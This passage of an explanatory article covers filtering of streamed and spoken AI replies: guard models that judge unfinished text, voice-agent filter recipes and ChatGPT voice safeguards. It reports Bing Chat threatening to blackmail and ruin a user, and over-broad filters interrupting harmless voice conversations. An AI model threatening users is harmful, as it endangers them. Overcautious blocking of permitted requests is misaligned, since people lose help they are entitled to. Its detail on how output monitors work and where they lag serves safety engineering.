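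Bing Chat, the search chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023, became a well-known example of deleting text after it is shown. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that the chatbot told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. The messages then disappeared. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the message that replaced them began "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic." Fox News quotes the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose describing a list of destructive acts that vanished in the same way.

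These accounts describe the chatbot as deleting its own messages. A separate filter that checks the text after it appears is a more likely explanation, although none of the accounts confirms it.

Lazar had already seen the threat by the time it was deleted, and the apology was false, because the chatbot had just been discussing the topic. He could prove what had happened only because he had recorded his screen. Most users don't do that, so they lose their evidence of a threat when it is deleted.

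DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, did the same with political subjects. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested it in Chinese and English for the German broadcaster DW, and the replies disappeared at different stages:

- A question about Xi Jinping's removal of presidential term limits got "Let's talk about something else" in place of an answer.
- A question about the Tiananmen massacre got the beginning of an answer, which stopped and gave way to the same line.
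- A question in English about whether Taiwan is a sovereign state got a complete answer of 662 words, which disappeared seconds later.

This pattern would fit a system that checks the question, the unfinished reply and the finished reply, though outside testing can't confirm that. In Chinese, DeepSeek often gave official slogans or declined to discuss a case. Those replies stayed on screen and probably came from the model itself.

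An answer of 662 words is about 4,000 characters, four times the limit that Microsoft guarantees. Anyone reading the text as it appeared could have read much of it. Li advised readers who use DeepSeek in English to save their answers fast. Removing an answer after showing it is a rather self-defeating form of censorship, because the user sees the answer and also learns that DeepSeek wants it hidden.

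PatternFly's *Conversation design guidelines*, which the software company Red Hat uses for its products, advise against simply deleting a message while it is streaming, because disappearing text is likely to confuse people. They recommend replacing the partial reply with a refusal or a suggestion of a safer topic. If the filter acts before any text appears, the application should show a message so that the user doesn't keep waiting. PatternFly also recommends buffered filtering, which checks text in small segments before displaying it, so text rarely has to disappear.

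This is professional advice, and PatternFly cites no experiment on vanishing text. The advice is also incomplete. Bing and DeepSeek both replaced the deleted text with a stock line, as PatternFly recommends, but didn't tell users in that line that anything had been removed. A better replacement would be "I've removed part of that answer because it broke our content rules." The application should add the same note to the conversation history.

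A voice agent has fewer options. It can discard audio it hasn't played yet, but the caller has already heard the half-sentence before the interruption, so whatever the agent says next has to make sense after it.

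## Guard models that judge unfinished replies

A guard model is a language model trained as a content filter. Most guard models learned from complete replies, but by the time a streamed reply is complete, the user has usually read or heard it. Since 2025, several research groups have trained guards on unfinished replies so that they can stop a harmful one partway through. Doing this without also stopping harmless replies is difficult.

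### Why fragments mislead a filter

Take a harmless piece of computing advice, "The best way to kill a Python process is to press Control-C", and cut it at three points:

- "The best way to kill a" could continue with "weed", "conversation" or "neighbour".
- "The best way to kill a Python" looks like advice about a snake, especially in a transcript without capital letters.
- "The best way to kill a Python process" is clearly about software.

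A filter that acts at the first or second cut blocks a harmless sentence, but one that lets every such opening through will release the start of a sentence that does end in "neighbour". The opening words are the same in both cases, so a filter must either decide before the ending arrives or wait for it.

Even a fixed rule can give a different result as more text arrives. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) gives the example of a rule that looks for the whole word "color". The rule matches when the text so far ends in "color", but the match disappears if the next piece begins with "s". Frost's filter applies its rules to the text so far and holds back any piece that completes a forbidden match, because released text cannot be recalled.

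In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on complete replies, then ran them on unfinished replies after every new token. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless replies when it judged them whole and 36.8% when it judged them as they grew. Smaller versions did better on growing text, wrongly flagging 20.8% with 1.5 billion parameters and 12.4% with half a billion, so using a bigger model does not solve the problem.

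Part of the trouble is probably the number of chances for error. The harmless replies in this dataset average 216 words, so a classifier that judges after every token makes more than 200 decisions per reply on average.

Repeated checking also wastes computation. A guard that rereads the whole reply after every 32 new tokens checks a 320-token reply ten times and reads 1,760 tokens in total. Guards designed for streaming keep their earlier results and read each token once.

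### The Streaming Content Monitor: counting harmful tokens

Li, Sheng and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor to score every token as it arrives. This required training data with a label on each word, which they made as follows:

1. They collected about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, including harmful replies from a model without safety training.
2. A language model labelled each sentence in the replies as harmful or harmless.
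3. In harmful sentences, software marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the remaining words as harmless.

The third step is crude because it marks every noun in a harmful sentence, even nouns unrelated to the harm. But the researchers tried two subtler methods, including asking GPT-4o-mini to delete the harmful words, and both gave worse results.

During training, a second scorer judges the complete reply, and the training penalizes disagreement between the two levels. If *r* is the harm score for the whole reply and *t* is the highest score of any token in it, the training tries to raise

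1 − *r* + *r* × *t*.

With *r* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.2, the result is only 0.28, because the reply looks harmful but no token does. Raising *t* to 0.9 brings the result to 0.91. This difference trains the monitor to find harmful tokens in harmful replies. The researchers discard the second scorer after training.

In use, the monitor counts the tokens whose scores pass a threshold and stops the reply when the count reaches *k*. The main tests used *k* = 4. Operators can raise *k* to stop fewer harmless replies, but the monitor then misses more harmful ones.

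Researchers usually summarize such results with an F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the filter flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both fractions are high. Averaged over harmful and harmless replies, the 7-billion-parameter monitor scored 97.5. The ordinary classifier of the same size scored 92.8 on complete replies and 78.6 on growing ones. The monitor wrongly stopped just 2.3% of harmless replies, so training on fragments fixed most of the problem.

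The guard model stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average. The harmful replies in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words, or half a minute of speech. The percentage doesn't show how much harmful text a user would have seen, because some replies begin harmlessly.

Another weakness of the test is that nearly all the harmful replies answered harmful prompts, and the monitor reads the prompt too. Across the dataset, a filter that ignored the reply and flagged every harmful prompt would be right 78.5% of the time. The monitor does far better, but some of its speed may come from recognizing harmful prompts. Harmful replies to harmless prompts would be a harder test, but the dataset has only 160 of them.

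The count also never resets, so false alarms add up over a long reply. If each harmless token has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a 200-token reply has about a 2% chance of collecting at least four alarms, and an 800-token reply has about a 57% chance. An operator whose model writes long replies would need a higher *k* or a rule that discards old alarms.

### Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard: forecasting the rest

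Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, so an alarm on one token has no effect if the next looks safe.

Qwen3Guard's training data mark the point at which each reply turns harmful. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), several language models continued each reply from each token, and a guard model that judges whole replies rated the results. A token counted as the turning point if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a second model, given only the text up to that token, also judged it unsafe. The second check is needed because models sometimes produce harmful continuations from innocent openings.

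The guard labels borderline text "controversial", which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode treats as safe. On average it scored about two F1 points below the team's whole-reply guard, a fairly small drop given that it doesn't have to wait for the full reply.

StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues published in April 2026, drops the turning point and predicts what is likely to come next. Its training target for an unfinished reply is the average harm of possible continuations:

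target = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₆) / 16,

where each *h* is a harm score between 0 and 1. Four language models wrote four continuations each, and a whole-reply Qwen guard scored them. If twelve continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. "The best way to kill a" would get a low target if most continuations were about weeds and software, and a high one if the user had just asked how to get away with murder.

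StreamGuard flags a reply when two predictions in a row exceed 0.5. Its 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 score of 81.9 on six sets of replies, slightly above the 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size in strict mode. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream came closer, at 81.0, and the best guards that judge whole replies scored 83.6.

Kavumba and colleagues also tested timing on 813 harmful replies in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. StreamGuard acted by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, acted later in 2.5% and never acted in 4.9%. The corresponding figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. StreamGuard's F1 score was 97.5, but this doesn't measure false positives, because the set contains no harmless replies and precision is therefore automatically 100%.

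The researchers measured false alarms on harmless replies from XSTest, which share much of their wording with harmful requests. StreamGuard stopped 4.5% of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%.

When the researchers trained StreamGuard on the worst of the sixteen continuations instead of the average, it acted in time on 95.1% of harmful replies but also stopped 6.8% of harmless ones. Training on the mildest continuation lowered these figures to 82.5% and 4.1%.

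Because StreamGuard forecasts harm, it will stop a reply if 60% of the likely continuations are harmful, even though the other 40% would have been fine. The operator can't find out afterwards whether the reply would have become harmful, because the model never wrote the rest. The forecast also depends on the four models that wrote the continuations. If a conversational model writes harmful continuations less often than those four, StreamGuard will probably produce more false positives on its replies than the tests suggest.

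Streaming guards have to judge a reply before the rest of it has been generated. Researchers are still working on this problem, which is the starting point for *FreoStream* (2026).

### SentGuard: waiting for the end of a phrase

SentGuard, from June 2026, gets more context by waiting slightly longer. It holds text in a buffer until a punctuation mark arrives, judges the user's question together with the whole reply so far, and releases the new piece only if the verdict is safe. Meanwhile, the conversational model keeps writing. This is buffered filtering, like Azure's default mode, but in very small pieces.

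Because the software also cuts at commas, "However," would count as a sentence, and the pieces average about ten tokens.

The training data contain 8,900 complete conversations and 52,600 partial ones. For harmful replies, the researchers took most of the partial versions from just before and just after the first harmful sentence, so that the guard could learn where the verdict should change. Each version is labeled safe, uncertain or unsafe. In the tests, "uncertain" mostly counted as unsafe.

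Across five test sets, the sentence-based SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two pieces, compared with an average of 69.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of harmless replies, with rates ranging from 4.49% to 15.20% across the sets. Qwen3Guard-Stream had fewer false positives on two of the sets.

Training on partial conversations made a large difference. On WildGuardTest, one of the five sets, a version trained only on complete conversations caught 61.3% of harmful replies within two pieces, compared with 88.7% for the full version. General ability did not make up for a lack of this training. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5.5 to judge the text so far, it wrongly flagged an average of about 18% of harmless replies.

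*SentGuard* also estimates the added delay by replaying finished replies at different speeds. For a reply split into 16 pieces, with 36 milliseconds per check, pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Checking each piece while the model writes the next adds only 36 milliseconds, as long as the model produces no more than 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the checks start to fall behind and the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

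These figures cover the time to finish the whole reply. As on Azure, filling the buffer also delays the first words, by a quarter of a second for ten tokens at 40 tokens a second.

### What the tests measured

The papers measured different things, so the figures below can't rank the guards.

| Guard | How early it acted on harmful replies | Harmless replies stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
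| Streaming Content Monitor | After 18% of tokens, on average | 2.3% | No figure in milliseconds |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | By the end of the first harmful sentence in 89.9% | 4.6% | Relative speed only |
| StreamGuard | By the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% | 4.5% | 9.5 ms per token |
| SentGuard | Within two pieces in 90.5% | 7.4% | 36 ms per piece |

The false-positive rates come from different test sets, but both papers report a figure for XSTest, where StreamGuard stopped 4.5% of harmless replies and SentGuard stopped 4.6%.

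Whether StreamGuard is fast enough depends mainly on the speed of the model it monitors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 9.8 milliseconds to produce each token on the same type of hardware, so the largest StreamGuard only just kept up. A 70-billion-parameter model took 99.2 milliseconds, which left plenty of time for each check.

In all of these tests, the guards judged stored written replies rather than live conversation, so there were no speech-recognition errors, no interruptions and nobody waiting for an answer. Many of the prompts were also attempts to get harmful replies, which affects the scores more than one might expect.

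Suppose one in 1,000 replies from an ordinary service is harmful, and the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor checks them with its measured error rates. For every 1,000 replies, it would have a 97% chance of stopping the harmful one and would also stop about 23 harmless ones. About 96% of its stops would be mistakes, and its F1 score for harmful replies would be about 8 instead of 97.

Everyday conversation should cause fewer false alarms than the test did, because over a third of the harmless test replies answered harmful prompts. But even if the false-positive rate were ten times lower, about 70% of the stops would still be mistakes. An operator should therefore choose the fallback on the assumption that most people who hear it have done nothing wrong.

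### Why sentences suit speech

Holding text back until the end of a sentence makes a chat window feel slower, because the window could otherwise show each token as it arrives. Many voice agents already hold text back this way. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* that a buffer between the model and the speech synthesizer collects tokens until they form a sentence. A filter can check the sentence at that point, adding only the time the check takes.

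LiveKit's *LLM-Powered Content Filter*, a recipe from a company that makes software for voice agents, works this way:

1. The main model's reply goes into a buffer.
2. When a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark appears, the program sends the sentence to a second language model, which must answer "APPROPRIATE" or "INAPPROPRIATE".
3. If the sentence passes, the program sends it to the speech synthesizer.
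4. If it fails, the program sends the words "Content filtered." instead and ends the reply.

As in Azure's buffered mode, the caller hears nothing from a blocked sentence.

LiveKit's example filter bans any mention of strawberries, so it is clearly a demonstration, and it would need several fixes before real use. It treats every full stop as the end of a sentence, so it could cut "Dr. Smith" or "3.5 milligrams" in half. Qiu and colleagues' buffer avoids this with exceptions for abbreviations and decimals. LiveKit's program also never checks words after the last punctuation mark. If the check crashes, the program sends "[Error in content filtering]" to the synthesizer, which presumably reads it aloud to the caller.

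The most serious weakness is that the second model receives each sentence alone. It could block "Then you kill it" even when the previous sentence was about a frozen program, and it could pass harmful instructions whose individual steps all look innocent. SentGuard avoids both problems by judging the question and everything said so far, and a developer could do the same in LiveKit's recipe by sending more text with each check.

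A guard that scores tokens could also work with a sentence buffer. It would score each token as it arrived, and the program would release the sentence only if the guard raised no alarm. When the sentence ended, only the last token would still need checking, which takes StreamGuard about 10 milliseconds. Kavumba and colleagues' timing test suits this design well. A guard that acts "by the end of the harmful sentence" may let the user read nearly all of it when text appears token by token, but with a sentence buffer the user would hear none of it. None of these papers tests the combination, but it looks better for a voice agent than either approach alone.

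### A delay budget for the first sentence

A caller is most likely to notice the filter's delay on the first sentence of a reply. Qiu and colleagues measured an average of 755 milliseconds from the start of the model's work to the first sound in a working pipeline. The budget below adds a filter check and the silence that their system waits for before deciding that the user has finished.

| Step | Time | Basis |
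|---|---|---|
| Silence after the user stops | 700 ms | Setting in the tutorial |
| First token from the model | 296 ms | Measured |
| Completing the first sentence | 143 ms | Measured |
| Filter check | 36 ms or 457 ms | Assumed |
| First sound from the synthesizer | 316 ms | Measured |
| Total | 1,491 ms or 1,912 ms | |

The lower figure for the check is SentGuard's, measured on different hardware. The higher figure is GPT-4.1-mini's median time to first token in Qiu and colleagues' tests. It stands in for the time a general model would take to give a one-word verdict, as in LiveKit's recipe. The budget also assumes that transcription finishes during the 700 milliseconds of silence. If it doesn't, the total will be higher.

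Without a filter, the wait is 1,455 milliseconds, about seven times the usual gap between human speakers. A specialized guard adds 2% to that and a general model adds 31%. A developer who wants a faster agent should therefore look first at the silence setting, then replace a general model with a small guard, and only then consider whether to drop the filter.

The length of the first sentence also affects the delay. The self-hosted model in the tutorial took 34 milliseconds per token, so it generated about four tokens in 143 milliseconds. An opening sentence of 20 tokens would take about 680 milliseconds, which adds more delay than the slower filter does. Developers can instruct the model to start with something short, such as "Good question," but that gives the filter almost nothing to judge.

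After the first sentence, the checks should rarely cause a pause, because the program can check each sentence while the voice speaks the previous one.

Blocking a sentence causes a much longer delay if the system then tries again. The Qwen team tested a setup that deleted the flagged text and had the model rewrite it, up to five times. With mostly harmful prompts, the share of replies that another model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, but users had to wait for an average of 70 extra tokens. At 34 milliseconds each, that is 2.4 seconds of silence on a call, so the system would need something to say in the meantime.

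All of this depends on having text to check before the voice speaks. Some newer models produce audio directly. *SentGuard* covers only text and notes that harmful content in audio may unfold without clear sentence boundaries, so a guard for those models would need another way to divide speech.

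## ChatGPT's voice mode: from a stock sentence to graded interruption

ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, ran on GPT-4o, a model that takes in audio and produces speech directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the model's average response time as 320 milliseconds. A filter rejection could end the conversation, and users also reported that a stock sentence interrupted ordinary talk. In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time and has gentler ways to respond when a filter is triggered. Its speech is also harder to check because it doesn't come in separate turns.

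### A filter for the wrong voice

Speech can go wrong in ways that a transcript doesn't show. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices and added an output filter that checked the audio as the model generated it. If the voice didn't match the preset the user had chosen, the filter blocked the output and the system ended the conversation.

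In OpenAI's internal tests, this filter caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% to 5% of its alarms were false.

That sounds excellent, but precision depends on how many of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, and the system card doesn't give that number. Suppose it was half, with 1,000 conversations of each kind. The filter flags all 1,000 bad ones, and a precision of 0.96 means that it also flags

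1,000/0.96 − 1,000 ≈ 42

good ones. Now suppose that in real use only one conversation in 1,000 contains a wrong voice. The filter would end that conversation and about 42 harmless ones, so about 98% of the disconnections would be mistakes. Both assumptions are guesses, but OpenAI did describe the fault as rare. OpenAI also acknowledged that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than it needed to.

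Alongside this filter, a text classifier checked transcripts of both sides of the conversation and blocked replies in certain high-severity categories. It also blocked replies when the user's words contained erotic or violent language. Another filter blocked music.

### "My guidelines won't let me talk about that"

In autumn 2024, users complained about interruptions in a thread on OpenAI's forum called *My guidelines wont let me talk about that/ BUG*. The first poster said that a different voice broke into normal conversation with that sentence, and then the usual voice apologized for a bug and moved on. The interruptions were so frequent that the poster gave up. Others reported the same experience while talking about programming, physics, X-ray images and a Japanese phrase.

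A user in *Advanced audio mode constantly keeps flagging my input* asked how to prepare broccoli for the most nutritional value. Halfway through the answer, the assistant announced that the topic was against policy. It also cited the policy when the user asked about black holes and when they asked for a list of African countries.

Many of the complaints involve long conversations, which give a filter more chances to make a mistake, but several users said the interruptions also became more frequent as they talked. One found that starting a new conversation helped for a few minutes. That matches Anthropic's warning that one block leads to more unless the developer resets the history.

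Other complaints come from people speaking or learning a foreign language. One German speaker suspected that the software was transcribing German as nonsense and then flagging the nonsense. This is plausible because one of the filters worked from transcripts. But the user with the broccoli question had the same trouble in English, Finnish and Tagalog.

These posts show that the interruptions happened, but not how often or why. People whose conversations went smoothly had little reason to post. A commenter in *Advanced voice mode constantly interrupting me* pointed out that users notice when a filter blocks a harmless reply but not when it lets a harmful one through, so a forum records only one kind of error. The change of voice suggests that a separate system was playing a stock line, but some interruptions could have been model refusals.

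Whatever the cause, the stock sentence was a poor fallback because it interrupted answers in the wrong voice and had nothing to do with the subject. The assistant couldn't explain it either. *Frustration with Over-Censorship in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode* describes a user who heard the sentence every minute or two while discussing Roman emperors. When the user asked why, the assistant agreed to carry on but gave no reason. If a filter outside the model had blocked the reply, the model probably had no record of the reason. Violent words might explain the interruptions about Roman emperors, but probably not the one about broccoli.

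### GPT-Live's graded responses

GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes harder questions to a text model and keeps talking while that model works.

Newer models have already replaced the original ones in ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists GPT-Live-1.1 and a version called Quip as the current models, and gives December 11, 2026 as the closing date for Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-Live-1.1 became available to outside developers on November 19, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

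OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes filters that check both the user's speech and the model's as the conversation unfolds. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can:

- steer the reply in a safer direction, or interrupt it
- play a spoken safety message
- show support resources as text
- end the conversation, in higher-risk cases.

Steering should be the least disruptive, because people also change direction mid-sentence when they reconsider. Showing a helpline number as text doesn't interrupt anyone, and the number stays on the screen after the user would have forgotten a spoken one. But ChatGPT's voice mode also works in cars and on locked phones, where the user may not be able to read the screen.

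OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing support for conversations about self-harm, which includes offering a crisis helpline. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also notify the parent when the teenager shows signs of suicidal intent.

For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can still use the harshest response, which is to interrupt and end the call. They can also "degrade user experience for repeated abuse", a phrase that OpenAI doesn't explain. The help page's answer to "Why did my Voice conversation end?" mentions only limits on usage, session length and context, so a user cut off by a monitor's mistake could easily assume that the call had reached one of those limits.

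Having several responses makes a false positive much less disruptive. The 2024 voice filter had one threshold and ended every call that scored above it. With graded responses, an operator can steer the reply at a low score, where many alarms are false, and hang up only at a high one. This would catch more harmful speech without ending more harmless calls. The system card doesn't give the thresholds or how often the system uses each response.

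### What the safety scores measure

OpenAI compared GPT-Live with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of difficult prompts. One set came from real users who had agreed to share their audio. For the other, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. Higher scores mean safer replies.

| Category | Advanced Voice, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Advanced Voice, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
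|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

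The smaller model for free users improved similarly, with its score for illicit behavior on real prompts rising from 0.60 to 0.94. GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance fell, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison on real prompts is biased toward the new models. OpenAI built that set around cases where the old models hadn't given ideal replies, so a new model that made different mistakes would score higher even if it were no better overall. This is less of a problem for the synthetic prompts, where most of the larger gains appear. OpenAI aimed those at weak areas, but based them on its policies rather than on past failures.

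The scores measure the safety of the model's replies, not how often the filters interrupt harmless speech or how an interruption feels to the person on the call. The system card's other main test doesn't measure these either, because the testers who tried to provoke harmful replies worked without the system-level safeguards.

OpenAI has evidence that GPT-Live is more pleasant to talk to than Advanced Voice Mode. Raters who held matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes strongly preferred GPT-Live, including in how it handled interruptions. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the language-tutoring company Speak reports almost 80% fewer cases of the tutor cutting in before a learner had finished thinking than with earlier systems. That figure does not cover interruptions by a filter.

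OpenAI already has a method that could supply the missing figure. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes a silent test before launch, in which GPT-Live processed a share of real ChatGPT calls while users continued to hear the old system. The test was meant to find engineering faults. If OpenAI tested a filter in the same way, reviewers could count how often it would have stopped a harmless reply, without exposing users to its mistakes.

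The July scores may not apply to the models that people use now. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1.

### Turning continuous speech into messages

Earlier voice systems used a small program called a turn detector to determine when the user had finished speaking. Errors in its timing either cut the user off or made the reply feel slow. GPT-Live has no turn detector in its audio path.

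Uberti and Malkani explain that sound travels between the user and the voice model on its own fast path. Tools, text models and other application work run separately, so a slow one can delay its own result but not the sound. ChatGPT therefore probably relies on asynchronous filtering, because a check that can't delay the sound can't hold back a bad sentence. They don't specify where the filters run, but steering and interrupting are both responses to speech that has already started.

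Parts of OpenAI's safety system still expect separate messages from the user and the assistant. The server therefore has to create them:

1. It uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who is speaking.
2. It puts the speech into a provisional message. The wording, the timing and even the speaker can change as more audio arrives.
3. Once one person has held the floor long enough, it makes the message final.

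Overlapping speech makes this harder. A caller might be halfway through reading out a threatening letter when the assistant murmurs "okay". If the server ignores the murmur, the letter stays in one message that begins "My neighbour wrote this to me". If it counts the murmur as a separate turn, the second half of the letter becomes a new message, and a filter that checks that message alone will treat the threats as the caller's own. OpenAI's server tries to leave out brief acknowledgements but keep real interjections, though the two can't be cleanly separated.

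Waiting longer makes the messages more reliable but delays every check that depends on them. The server keeps a provisional view of the conversation, which the chat window shows, and a final record, which goes to analytics. Uberti and Malkani don't specify which of these the safety checks use. Checking the provisional view may mean acting on words that are later corrected in the transcript, but waiting for the final record may mean acting after the user has heard the whole sentence.

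### Checks for models that take turns

Developers who build on OpenAI's older voice models can rely on turns. The 100-character check described earlier comes from the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for such applications. The SDK also checks the complete transcript. Developers can choose a longer interval, such as 500 characters, or check only once at the end.

These settings matter less if the text arrives quickly. At 360 characters a second, the speed one user timed for a written reply, the first 100 characters would be ready after 0.3 seconds. A 900-character reply takes a minute to speak, but its transcript would be complete after 2.5 seconds, so even a single check of the finished transcript could stop most of the speech.

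LiteLLM delays the model's reply until its filter has checked the user's words. It turns off automatic replies when a call connects, then checks the transcript of each turn. If the transcript passes, LiteLLM triggers a reply. If it fails, LiteLLM cancels any reply in progress and has the model speak a warning.

The manual's example of a warning is "Content blocked: keyword 'system update' detected (Prompt injection attempt)". A caller to a computer helpdesk could easily mention a system update, and would then hear an accusation in engineers' jargon. LiteLLM also lets the operator end the session after one violation or a set number of them, so the same mistake could cut the caller off.

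The filter checks a transcript, while the model responds to the audio. Separate software produces the transcript, which OpenAI describes as only a rough guide to what the user said. A transcription error can therefore cause the filter to block a harmless question that the model interpreted correctly, much as the German speaker suspected.

Operators also need to check that the filter is running. Only LiteLLM's own filter supports this mode. If an operator configures a different one, LiteLLM logs an error and starts without it, leaving the calls unfiltered.

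LiteLLM's method won't work with GPT-Live in this form. LiveKit, whose software connects voice agents to GPT-Live, explains that an application can't control when the model starts or cancels a reply. The model controls that timing, so there is no pause in which to run the check.

### Whether text still runs ahead of speech

A turn-based model can write its whole reply in a few seconds, while the voice is still on the first sentence. That head start lets the Agents SDK stop a reply before the user hears the unsafe part, but GPT-Live probably has little head start.

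GPT-Live's transcript presumably can't run far ahead of the sound the user hears, though this is an inference from how the model works. GPT-Live keeps adjusting to what the user is doing, so if it generated a minute of speech in advance, it would have to discard most of it whenever the user said "wait". It therefore presumably generates sound at about the speed people hear it, which limits how far ahead the transcript can get.

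In its developer instructions, *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, OpenAI describes a transcript that arrives in small fragments, sometimes unevenly, with approximate times. One sample fragment contains two words and covers 200 milliseconds. Developers who want to check speech before playing it must hold the audio and wait for its transcript, which also suggests that the text does not always come first. LiveKit says its finished transcript of a turn arrives after the speech, although the fragments come sooner. None of these sources measures the gap between text and sound.

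If text and speech do arrive together, a check every 100 characters comes far too late. The user has already heard nearly seven seconds of speech before the check starts. Developers would need to check more often. The longest exposure to a harmful word would be roughly

time between checks + transcript delay + time for the check + time to stop the sound.

Suppose the application checks once a second, and the transcript delay and stopping the sound add half a second in total. With SentGuard, which takes 36 milliseconds per check, the exposure is about 1.5 seconds, or four words. With a small general model that takes 457 milliseconds, it is about 2 seconds, or five words. That would be acceptable for many products, but checking this often means judging more unfinished sentences, where guard models make many of their mistakes.

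When GPT-Live passes a question to another model, the answer still exists as text before it is spoken. LiveKit describes a mode in which the developer's own program writes the answer and sends it to the voice model to say. The program could filter the complete answer before sending it. The voice model may then paraphrase the answer, so the filter can't guarantee that the spoken version is safe, but it covers the long factual replies that are most likely to contain dangerous detail. The voice model's own small talk would still need a live check.

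### Controls in the GPT-Live API

OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* recommends that most applications check the transcripts while the conversation continues. If a check finds a problem, the application sends the model a corrective instruction. In OpenAI's example, the instruction is to stop speaking, drop the request, refuse briefly and wait. This is a much better fallback than the stock sentence of 2024, because the user hears the refusal in the same voice and the model has a record of why it stopped.

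The application should also block any action connected with the request. If an agent has already promised a refund, the application can still stop the payment. OpenAI advises developers to block an action that needs approval if its check fails or times out. On Azure, by contrast, text requests go through unfiltered if Microsoft's filter is down.

A corrective instruction may not work immediately. The API acknowledges the instruction when it should have reached the model, but the model may speak before it has used the whole instruction. An application that has to stop the sound must mute its own playback and discard any audio waiting to be played. The API's mute command mutes only the caller's microphone. The application must also keep track of what the user has heard, because the audio on GPT-Live's WebSocket connection has no timing information or end marker, as OpenAI's *Connect a server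 to GPT-Live* explains.

Muting a reply may lead GPT-Live to refer back to something the user never heard, because it can't delete the unplayed part from its history as OpenAI's turn-based models can. A developer could add a silent note such as "The caller did not hear your last answer", since the API accepts background facts that the model isn't supposed to say aloud. Neither OpenAI nor LiveKit describes a test of this approach.

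When a session has used more than 90% of its context, GPT-Live switches to a replacement session that receives the original instructions and a shortened history of up to 8,192 tokens. A correction from early in a long call could be lost from that history, so the application should keep its own copy in case the correction needs repeating.

OpenAI also describes buffered filtering for developers who can't accept any exposure. The application holds the audio until the speaker pauses, checks the transcript of that segment, and then plays or discards it. OpenAI warns that this adds delay but doesn't estimate how much. If the sound arrives in real time, the first word of a four-second sentence waits four seconds for the sentence to end. Detecting the pause at LiveKit's setting adds about half a second, for a total of at least 4.5 seconds. In the text-based pipeline described earlier, a short first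 sentence was ready to check after 143 milliseconds.

The delay would continue throughout the call. The user's replies would reach the model several seconds after it had finished the sentences they answered, and its "mm-hmm" would arrive after the user had moved on. That defeats the purpose of a full-duplex model. An operator that must check every sentence before anyone hears it should probably use a pipeline that writes text first, and accept more rigid turn-taking.

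Scripted replies are also awkward because GPT-Live can't reliably speak a sentence word for word. LiveKit can add a separate speech synthesizer, but the model doesn't receive the synthesizer's audio and may talk over it. OpenAI recommends playing a recorded clip and controlling the model's output until the clip ends. Unless the recording matches the voice on the call, users will again hear a different voice interrupt the conversation. Developers can avoid this by recording the line beforehand in each voice and language they offer.

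## A storytelling robot and a live-stream host

ELLA, a robot that tells stories to a four-year-old, and Ottilie, a sales host on a live stream, both lose their audience if they go quiet for long. When a filter blocks one of ELLA's replies, its model writes another. Ottilie keeps chatting while it prepares each answer, so most viewers won't notice if an answer never comes. Ottilie's filter also checks its fallback lines. In 2023, the live-streaming site Twitch suspended an AI sitcom after the show's backup model produced offensive lines that no filter stopped.

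### ELLA: reviewed stories and live replies

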